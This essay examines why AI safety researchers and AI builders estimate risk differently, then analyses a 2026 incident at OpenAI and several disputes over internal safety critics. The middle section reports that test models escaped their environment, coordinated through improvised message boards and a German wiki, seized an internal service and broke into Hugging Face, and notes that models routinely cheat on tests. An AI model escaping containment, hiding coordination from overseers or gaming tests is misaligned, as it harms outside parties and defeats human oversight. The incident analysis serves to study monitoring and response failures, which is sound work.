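The typical safety researcher's estimate of the danger from AI is now six times the typical builder's, although nobody has changed their mind. So the gap doesn't mean that building AI makes people complacent or that safety research makes them anxious, though someone who surveyed the two professions might conclude either.

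*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and found a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an older survey of AI safety researchers, found medians of 20% and 30% on two questions about existential risk.

Self-selection requires people to hold widely different views before they choose a profession, and AI researchers' views differ enough that they could easily sort themselves this way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reanalysed the answers of 1,321 of the surveyed authors and found that the middle 90% of their risk estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

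Even the choice to attend an evening event can select for people with very different views of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median on a similar question. The wording differed slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, but the paper lists self-selection first among the likely reasons for the gap.

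In the invented example, 140 of the most worried graduates became builders and 60 became safety researchers, because there are far more jobs in building. We should therefore expect AI companies to employ many worried people, and they do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described leading AI researchers who put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a figure close to 10%, according to Fortune (2026). He is a safety researcher, but more than 1,300 people across the frontier companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow AI down.

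Self-selection also affects who answers surveys. AI Impacts, which ran the survey of AI authors, invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the danger for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the real median among AI researchers is below 5%, and the gap between them and safety researchers is wider than it looks.

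AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it gave different versions of the question to randomly chosen respondents, and that each version produced a median of 5% or 10%. This is a good answer to the complaint about wording, at least for the people who took part, but it doesn't show how those who declined would have answered.

The example shows that a gap can arise without bias, but the real gap could have several causes. A graduate who puts the risk at 5% when joining an AI company might lower that estimate to 2% after three years among confident colleagues. To measure such a change, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they took their jobs, and none of these surveys did.

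### Researchers in industry and at universities

Comparing researchers in industry with those at universities gives a rough test of identity's effect. If working among people who value building makes researchers play down danger, those at companies should be less worried than academics in the same field. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both groups. The overall median had also been 5% in 2022, before ChatGPT brought the companies much more money and attention.

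A more recent panel also found little difference between professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy professionals did not differ systematically in the first three months. Those forecasts were mostly about AI's progress and its effects on society. The institute's 2026 summary of the panel's catastrophe forecasts doesn't break them down by profession.

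AI experts at universities trust AI companies less than experts who work for companies do. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States. In the survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies.

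Loyalty could explain this difference, because people who identify with a company have a reason to think well of it. But people who distrust AI companies are also less likely to join one, and those inside may know about precautions that outsiders don't see. The share of women in each sector might affect the comparison too, because 63% of male experts in the same survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Almost four in ten of the company experts still had little or no confidence in their own industry.

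Koçak and colleagues also found that podcast guests in technical jobs in industry drew fewer pessimistic conclusions about AI than academic guests did, as builder identity would predict. However, these were well-known people speaking in public, sometimes about their own products. An executive who privately thought the risk was high would have good commercial reasons not to say so.

Self-interest and identity are especially hard to tell apart when a question affects people's daily work. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public. Of the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be able to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since easier access to data speeds up practitioners' work and may help their careers.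 They counted academics and people from industry together as practitioners, so their results can't show whether academics and industry practitioners differ.

A more basic limitation is that these surveys recorded where people worked but not how strongly they identified with building. Many academics build systems and are proud of them, while some people in industry see their work as just a job. Averaging over everyone in each sector could therefore hide a real effect of builder identity.

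Surveys also reach few people at the companies where builder identity is probably strongest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on AI risk, but only 9 of those who named their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company. The best evidence about builders' beliefs therefore comes mostly from people who work outside these companies.

Self-selection explains more of the present evidence than the alternatives, and with fewer assumptions. It accounts for the large gap between safety researchers and everyone else, the worried people inside AI companies, and the similar answers from academics and industry researchers. Ignorance probably contributes a little to the gap. Identity may affect how much people trust their employers, but there is little sign in these surveys that it lowers builders' estimates of catastrophic risk.

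### Safety researchers are a group too

Safety researchers have as much reason as builders to defend what their group believes. A safety researcher who decides that the risk is negligible loses the main reason for doing the job, and may also lose friends and funding. Identity-protective reasoning could therefore lead safety researchers to dismiss reassuring results, just as it could lead builders to dismiss worrying ones.

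Ignorance could also explain either group's views. An engineer might say that safety researchers worry because they know too little about machine learning, and note that those in Field's survey were less familiar with some of the harder machine learning topics. This argument is no stronger or weaker than the claim that builders are calm because they haven't read the safety literature.

Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, so their answers may reflect the views of one programme more than those of the whole profession. The fellowship also funded the study, and Field was a fellow. The conclusion that sceptics haven't read enough also suits people who write safety research. None of this makes the data wrong, and Field reports that the readings had no clear effect, which counts against that conclusion.

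In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how far AI safety researchers keep to themselves, comparing them with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased decisions and unaccountable uses of AI. Both groups warn about AI, but they often disagree about what matters. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. From an engineering perspective, ethics researchers' recommendations can seem too vague to put into code. Roytburg and Miller also say that AI safety has been heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and treats preventing extinction as a moral priority. Safety researchers therefore have a shared moral purpose and a visible out-group, both of which tend to strengthen people's identification with their group.

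Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random.

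The paper also concludes that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety and ethics. Its own check weakens this conclusion, since the figure was still 52.9% after the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. Most of the concentration arises because a few authors have very many co-authors, which is common in science. In addition, 51% of the authors in the co-author network had used terms from both fields in their papers.

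It is also unclear who counts as a safety researcher. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 4,317 of the same papers and agreed with 81% of the "ethics" labels but only 27% of the "safety" ones. Most of the other "safety" papers were about reliability or were general machine learning that happened to use words like "safe". Much of the map's "safety" community may therefore be ordinary machine-learning researchers, including some builders.

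Even complete co-authorship data would be weak evidence of loyalty, because people write papers with those who work on the same problem. A safety researcher who never writes with an ethicist may still read and respect the ethicist's work. But the separation between the two groups could limit the criticism that safety researchers hear, much as the long-standing engineering teams that Katz and Allen studied talked less with people outside the team.

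A better test of bias is whether worried people make worse predictions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey that asked people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Three-quarters of the respondents had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Their median forecasts for tests of AI's ability to do AI research were mostly right. The group evidently judged near-term progress well despite being worried, though predicting a test score a year ahead is much easier than predicting a catastrophe.

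None of these surveys measured how safety researchers respond to good news. A red team that expects AI to be disastrous may be quicker to call a borderline result serious, which would raise the false-alarm rate that the engineer's manager complains about. The company could check for this by asking the testers beforehand how many failures in forty they would accept. If they set the limit at fifteen and then call eleven failures alarming, that would support the manager's complaint.

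## Why did OpenAI staff not act on early warnings before the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier, but the managers who later handled the problem did not know about those signs. The public record best fits the explanation that responsibility inside OpenAI was unclear. There is some evidence that staff had grown used to models misbehaving, but hardly any that builders took the misbehaviour as a sign of a capable model.

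Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI had reason to word the report carefully. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company about the incident that same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### What staff saw, and when

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
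|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model using an improvised message board, and models going online without permission | OpenAI's account does not say |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to models that were using the message board during a test of hacking ability | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that models had taken control of it | Shut the service down, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
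| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's own models were the intruders | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July, four days after asking Hugging Face about the safety of its own data (Fortune, 2026).

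The technical report revealed that at least one OpenAI team had noticed the models' behaviour in late May, so that team failed either to believe the finding or to act on it. *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), a Washington Post story from 10 August carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, had earlier reported that OpenAI staff missed the behaviour for weeks, which suggested a failure to notice.

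The decision on 27 June to let the test run is the hardest to explain. A hacking alert during a hacking test, like a report from a red team that raises the alarm about almost everything, gives people little reason to change their minds. If the on-call staff had known only about the alert, their decision would have been easy to defend.

But staff had also investigated, and they knew that the models were passing messages through a service OpenAI had provided for something else and using it to reach other parts of the network. The models were supposed to be isolated, so staff had a good reason to stop the test whatever they thought of the alert.

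Staff responded much more strongly on 5 July. They took the affected service offline, removed the login details that models had misused, and reported a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI then believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The models were online again on 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

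The responders had treated the episode as a security fault, so they closed the holes they found but did not address the models' tendency to look for them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued the wrong aims) as of security.

In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead. Only the second wording is an admission that staff made a mistake. The post also lists weak escalation of early warnings among the causes.

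### Trial and error as a working habit

Several people who know OpenAI well blame its pace. In WIRED's August 2026 article *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI*, current and former employees described pressure to ship. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told The Washington Post that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving too fast to do things well. Toner is not neutral, since she resigned in 2023 after supporting an attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

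The most detailed criticism came from David Robinson, who resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

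Robinson thinks the problem is more fundamental than rules. In extracts reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He considered staying to push for change, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes".

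He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He writes that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Such colleagues might have helped, but NASA and Boeing employed many people with aviation experience and still mishandled their warnings.

Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, quotes online comments that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they held and sold. Robinson has also said he hired a public relations firm. Money may well explain why he could afford to speak, as it did for some of the engineers in *It's about power*, but that doesn't make him wrong about the company.

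A bigger limitation is that Robinson worked on launch reports, not incident response. His essay and his remark to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* are better evidence about how OpenAI generally works than about the decision on 27 June.

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in stages and learning from each one. It defended this approach in a 2025 statement quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. It argued that people who expect this will treat today's systems "with a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", as OpenAI did when it held back its early model GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, and therefore believes the best way to make the next system safe is to learn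 from the current one.

There is some evidence for this. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days and published an account of what it had missed. After several incidents, it also paused internal use of a new model designed to work for long periods. Staff turned the failures into tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in real use. Those tests would have been hard to write in advance because nobody knew how the model would fail.

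Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the 2025 statement when it appeared. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it tipped the company towards releasing a model unless someone had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. NASA's managers had asked for the same kind of proof before the Columbia accident.

Strictly speaking, iterative deployment did not cause the Hugging Face breach, because the models were still in an internal test. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody had a launch date to protect. Robinson's criticism applies better to the broader habit of trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That only works if someone studies what broke. OpenAI staff had two chances to do so before July, but the lessons did not reach the people who needed them.

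Pressure to ship could still have played a part. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, was also in the tests and had a smaller role in the breach. People who are always short of time may investigate less thoroughly, whichever model they are looking at.

The focus on launches may have affected where staff looked for danger. OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched them on for these tests. It had also removed some of the protections on the models its customers use. Part of this was deliberate, since a test of hacking ability would be useless if the model refused to hack. Still, OpenAI seems to have guarded more carefully against what a model might do after release than before it.

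Responding to Robinson's essay, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. He said that OpenAI does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" and had recently done both. He also listed improvements in security, monitoring and outside testing. Robinson's complaint was that OpenAI waits for failures before it acts, and these improvements address only whether it responds to them.

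### Had the warnings become normal?

In Diane Vaughan's account of NASA, engineers gradually accepted a warning sign because it had done no harm before. This partly fits what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI writes in its technical report that models have long cheated on tests, that all the leading ones do it, and that its staff have patched most of the tricks they have seen. It adds that users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut. People who deal with cheating models every week could easily take the message board for one more trick.

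The staff's response in early July looks even more like NASA's. They found an anomaly, analysed it, made a repair and carried on, as the shuttle's engineers did after each flight with a damaged O-ring.

This explanation has two problems. The managers who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board, so they could not have got used to it. Cheating had also become more common while OpenAI was training the model mainly responsible for the breach, but OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed its records afterwards. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had measured the damage to their O-rings flight by flight and written down why they accepted it.

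Normalisation is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the decision on 27 June, when the on-call staff did know about the message board. The notes those staff made at the time would help test it. Vaughan's theory would apply if they wrote that the models were behaving as usual, but not if they wrote that they had no authority to stop a research test.

### A warning without an owner

The managers leading the response still did not know about the message board eight days after on-call staff had found it, which is the strongest evidence that responsibility was unclear. The team that noticed the board in late May had not got the news to the managers either.

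OpenAI says its models' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A security engineer who sees a model break into an internal service has a vulnerability to fix, while an alignment researcher who sees a model asking other models for help has an odd result to study. Each could do their own job well without realising that the two observations were connected. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed had divided responsibility in a similar way.

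The company's remedies include new rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. These rules also suggest that not everyone knew this before. The technical report states that the on-call staff "advised" that the test need not stop, which leaves unclear who, if anyone, could have overruled them.

OpenAI's rapid growth probably made it harder for staff to act on early warnings. Calvin French-Owen worked there for just over a year, during which the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) notes that by the time he left, he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. When most people at a company are new, an employee who sees something odd may not know whom to tell.

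A separate episode may also show that information spread poorly within OpenAI. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reported in September that other OpenAI models had used a German programming wiki as a message board since May. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. According to Willison, the models' activity there stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI had stopped one group of models for this kind of behaviour five days before the on-call staff let another group continue.

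The date when OpenAI learned about the wiki is disputed, though. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers noticed the activity ended soon after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI came to the site. But the models might simply have finished their tasks in June, and Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials learned of the episode only some weeks before September. OpenAI has not said when it found out.

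Unclear responsibility is also a convenient explanation for a company to give, because it lets the company avoid blaming anyone in particular and offer a new procedure as the fix. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of behaviour and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. If the four are right, some of the people most eager to look for problems worked inside the company, and concern about liability is more likely to have held them back than pride in the models.

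Unclear responsibility does not explain everything. On 27 June the on-call staff took responsibility in that they investigated the alert and made a recommendation, but they seem to have misjudged how serious the problem was. Unclear responsibility explains much better why the finding from late May led to no action and why the managers in July knew so little.

### Did builders see a capable model?

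This explanation depends more on builder identity than the others considered here. An engineer who takes pride in making powerful systems might feel impressed before feeling worried when a model finds a clever way round an obstacle. The setting made this more likely, because the behaviour that should have alarmed staff was close to what they had been trying to produce. The test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, and OpenAI had trained the research prototype to be persistent and to work with other models.

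No published account includes a message, meeting note or interview in which an employee treated the early signs as good news. French-Owen described the early OpenAI as a group of "scientists and tinkerers", and tinkerers tend to enjoy surprises, but neither his description nor the purpose of the test shows what anyone thought in May or June.

Some commentators saw the July announcement as a boast about how powerful OpenAI's models were. Multiple people at OpenAI told The Information that the episode had shocked and unsettled the company. That counts against the idea that staff were proud of the breach, but some may still have admired the earlier signs, since a person can be impressed when a model escapes its test environment and still be horrified when it attacks another company.

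Anthropic's experience suggests that the causes were not unique to OpenAI. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked outside companies in three cases during testing, after a contractor mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's staff did not notice at first either. The two companies compete and hire similar people, so haste and a shared builder identity could both help explain their similar mistakes. However, part of Anthropic's case can be explained by the contractor's mistake alone.

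### How hindsight changes the picture

The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time because anyone reading the timeline knows how it ends. The on-call staff saw the 27 June alert alongside any others they handled that month, and OpenAI has not published how many there were or how many proved harmless. Their advice would look more reasonable if they had checked fifty similar alerts that spring and found them all harmless, and worse if this was the only one that involved models working together without permission.

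OpenAI's claims about its new monitors have the same weakness. The company calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from the breach, which wasn't available in June. A fairer test would be whether the system catches a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

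The main outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), studied how the models behaved, not why staff didn't act on early warnings. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first observation in late May. Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the review. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI for access and so have to weigh how hard they can push.

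The team in May is easier to excuse than the staff in June, because nobody in May knew that a few odd messages between models would lead to an attack on Hugging Face. By 27 June, the staff had confirmed that models were getting round the limits of their test, and they could have stopped the test while they found out more. They would have lost some time and computing power, but they could have judged that worthwhile without foreseeing the attack.

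OpenAI's new rule would probably have led the on-call staff to stop. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as NASA's rules did before Challenger. The on-call staff could not have shown that the alert of 27 June was false, because their investigation had confirmed it. But the rule would have helped only if someone had graded the alert as severe, and a person who sees a model's misbehavior as routine might not do that.

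## How have AI companies and their staff treated colleagues who press safety objections?

AI companies have usually answered internal critics politely and have often partly agreed with them. When a company has removed a critic, it has cited the person's conduct, such as mishandling confidential information, while the critic has said the removal was for raising the objection. Colleagues have often publicly sided with the critic. These patterns come from five well-known disputes and may not hold for ordinary objections, such as an engineer's request for two more weeks before a release.

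### Timnit Gebru and Google, 2020

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, so finding problems with AI was her job. She and several others, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that these models use a great deal of energy, pick up prejudices from training text too vast for anyone to check, and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand what they write. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

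A Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected and what exactly they had said. She wrote that if Google couldn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also complained to an internal mailing list that the company's diversity efforts were achieving nothing. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that her message to the list was not what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

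Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient. He also said the authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Both accounts could be true if Google had a reasonable rule, rarely enforced it, and then enforced it against a paper it disliked.

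More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter, and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, wrote that he was stunned. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her departure had made some employees doubt their place at Google, but he did not say the company had been wrong to end her employment. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and had been searching her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential files outside the company.

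Builder identity may have contributed to Google's reaction, since the paper criticised language models, which Google's engineers were proud of. Google also had a commercial stake in them. Gebru, who is black, had long criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities, so her race and sex may have affected how people saw her more than any division between builders and critics did.

### Jan Leike and OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

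Jan Leike had more authority than most critics. With Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, he led the Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to "shiny products".

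His objection was more about resources than any single finding. But a safety team with too little computing power runs fewer experiments, so the company has fewer safety findings to respond to.

Sutskever, who had backed the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, left the same week but sounded far happier. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence.

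In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and defended the company's record. He wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and had called for international governance of the technology before such calls were popular. He did not mention the promised computing power. Altman separately agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and moved its work into other groups. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research.

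Few people had left OpenAI with criticism as blunt as his, possibly because the company had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. That same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that these agreements barred people from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused anyway, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth.

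Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI told former employees that it would not do so, and it released most of them from the promise.

Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is poor evidence that they were content, and any warm farewell messages are hard to interpret. The agreements would also have kept critics quiet whether or not their former colleagues resented criticism, since people with mortgages and large shareholdings had a financial reason to comply, even if they felt no loyalty to other builders.

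Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that staff who stayed at OpenAI faced a "chilling effect" if they tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### The "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while working at a frontier AI company, and he said he had nothing to warn about at his current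 or former employers.

The signatories argued that AI company employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone outside the companies. In a passage quoted in The Hill, they wrote that whistleblower laws don't help much because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

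"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to retaliate against staff who made confidential information public after other channels had failed.

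OpenAI told Axios that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" (*OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). It pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. The company had announced the committee only a week before the letter, according to VentureBeat, and many of the committee's members sat on OpenAI's board. Employees who distrusted the company's leaders had little reason yet to trust either channel.

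At least one colleague, OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, objected in public. He supported whistleblower protections in principle but thought the last demand would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they judged it right. He argued that product teams would then stop inviting them to meetings. His worry was reasonable, because safety researchers can't examine a product that its builders hide from them. But the signatories had asked for this protection only where internal channels failed, and Achiam's argument doesn't address employees who have already tried those channels.

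The letter contained few details of any wrongdoing, as Platformer complained, so outsiders could judge only the rules it proposed. Some signatories may have had no details to give, as Nanda said of himself, and others may have feared that giving them would break their agreements.

Senator Schatz's office published a letter asking whether OpenAI followed the anti-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. Democratic lawmakers Warren and Trahan asked about a discrepancy between Altman's public comments and reports of what the company had done.

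### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic, September 2026

Jacob Coxon is the clearest example of a builder among these critics. He was on Anthropic's pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so his work helped make models more capable. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI.

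Coxon resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He was most worried about AI that could improve itself without human help. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted their fear in private. He urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

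Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger of AI but stayed at Anthropic, which he had just left. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces a post in which Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote, "Jacob is correct here." Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

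Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to raise their value and attract regulation that suits them. Coxon responded by telling Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). That removes one financial motive for him to exaggerate the danger, but not for people who stayed.

Hubinger and Marks already worked on safety, so their support doesn't show that Coxon changed anyone's mind. Builder identity would matter more to how his former teammates in pretraining reacted, since he was asking them to reconsider their own work. If some of them thought he had betrayed the team, they had little to gain by saying so publicly while his post was getting more than 115 million views.

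### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

Weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted on X in September to call for slower development or to highlight safety concerns, CNBC reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, set out their side in a letter to the company's safety committees. They gave further details on X:

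| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the breach | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep models easy to monitor | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
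| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. He received no details and nothing in writing. The three fired researchers denied leaking information to The Information for an article about OpenAI models that were harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such models. Balesni concluded that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, as reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in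 dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three employees it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR, 2026). In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also praised the three and strongly agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping models easy to monitor and giving outside auditors a place inside the company.

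OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three former employees broke or what information they mishandled. It could have legal reasons for saying little about them. Balesni invited the company to write to the three with specifics, which counts slightly in their favour, although he added that he didn't expect it to do so.

Both accounts could be partly true. The three wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation of the breach. Korbak could have followed that summer's custom in good faith and still broken a rule that managers considered clear. This would explain his conduct but not Wang's case, which involved an email inbox and no outside group.

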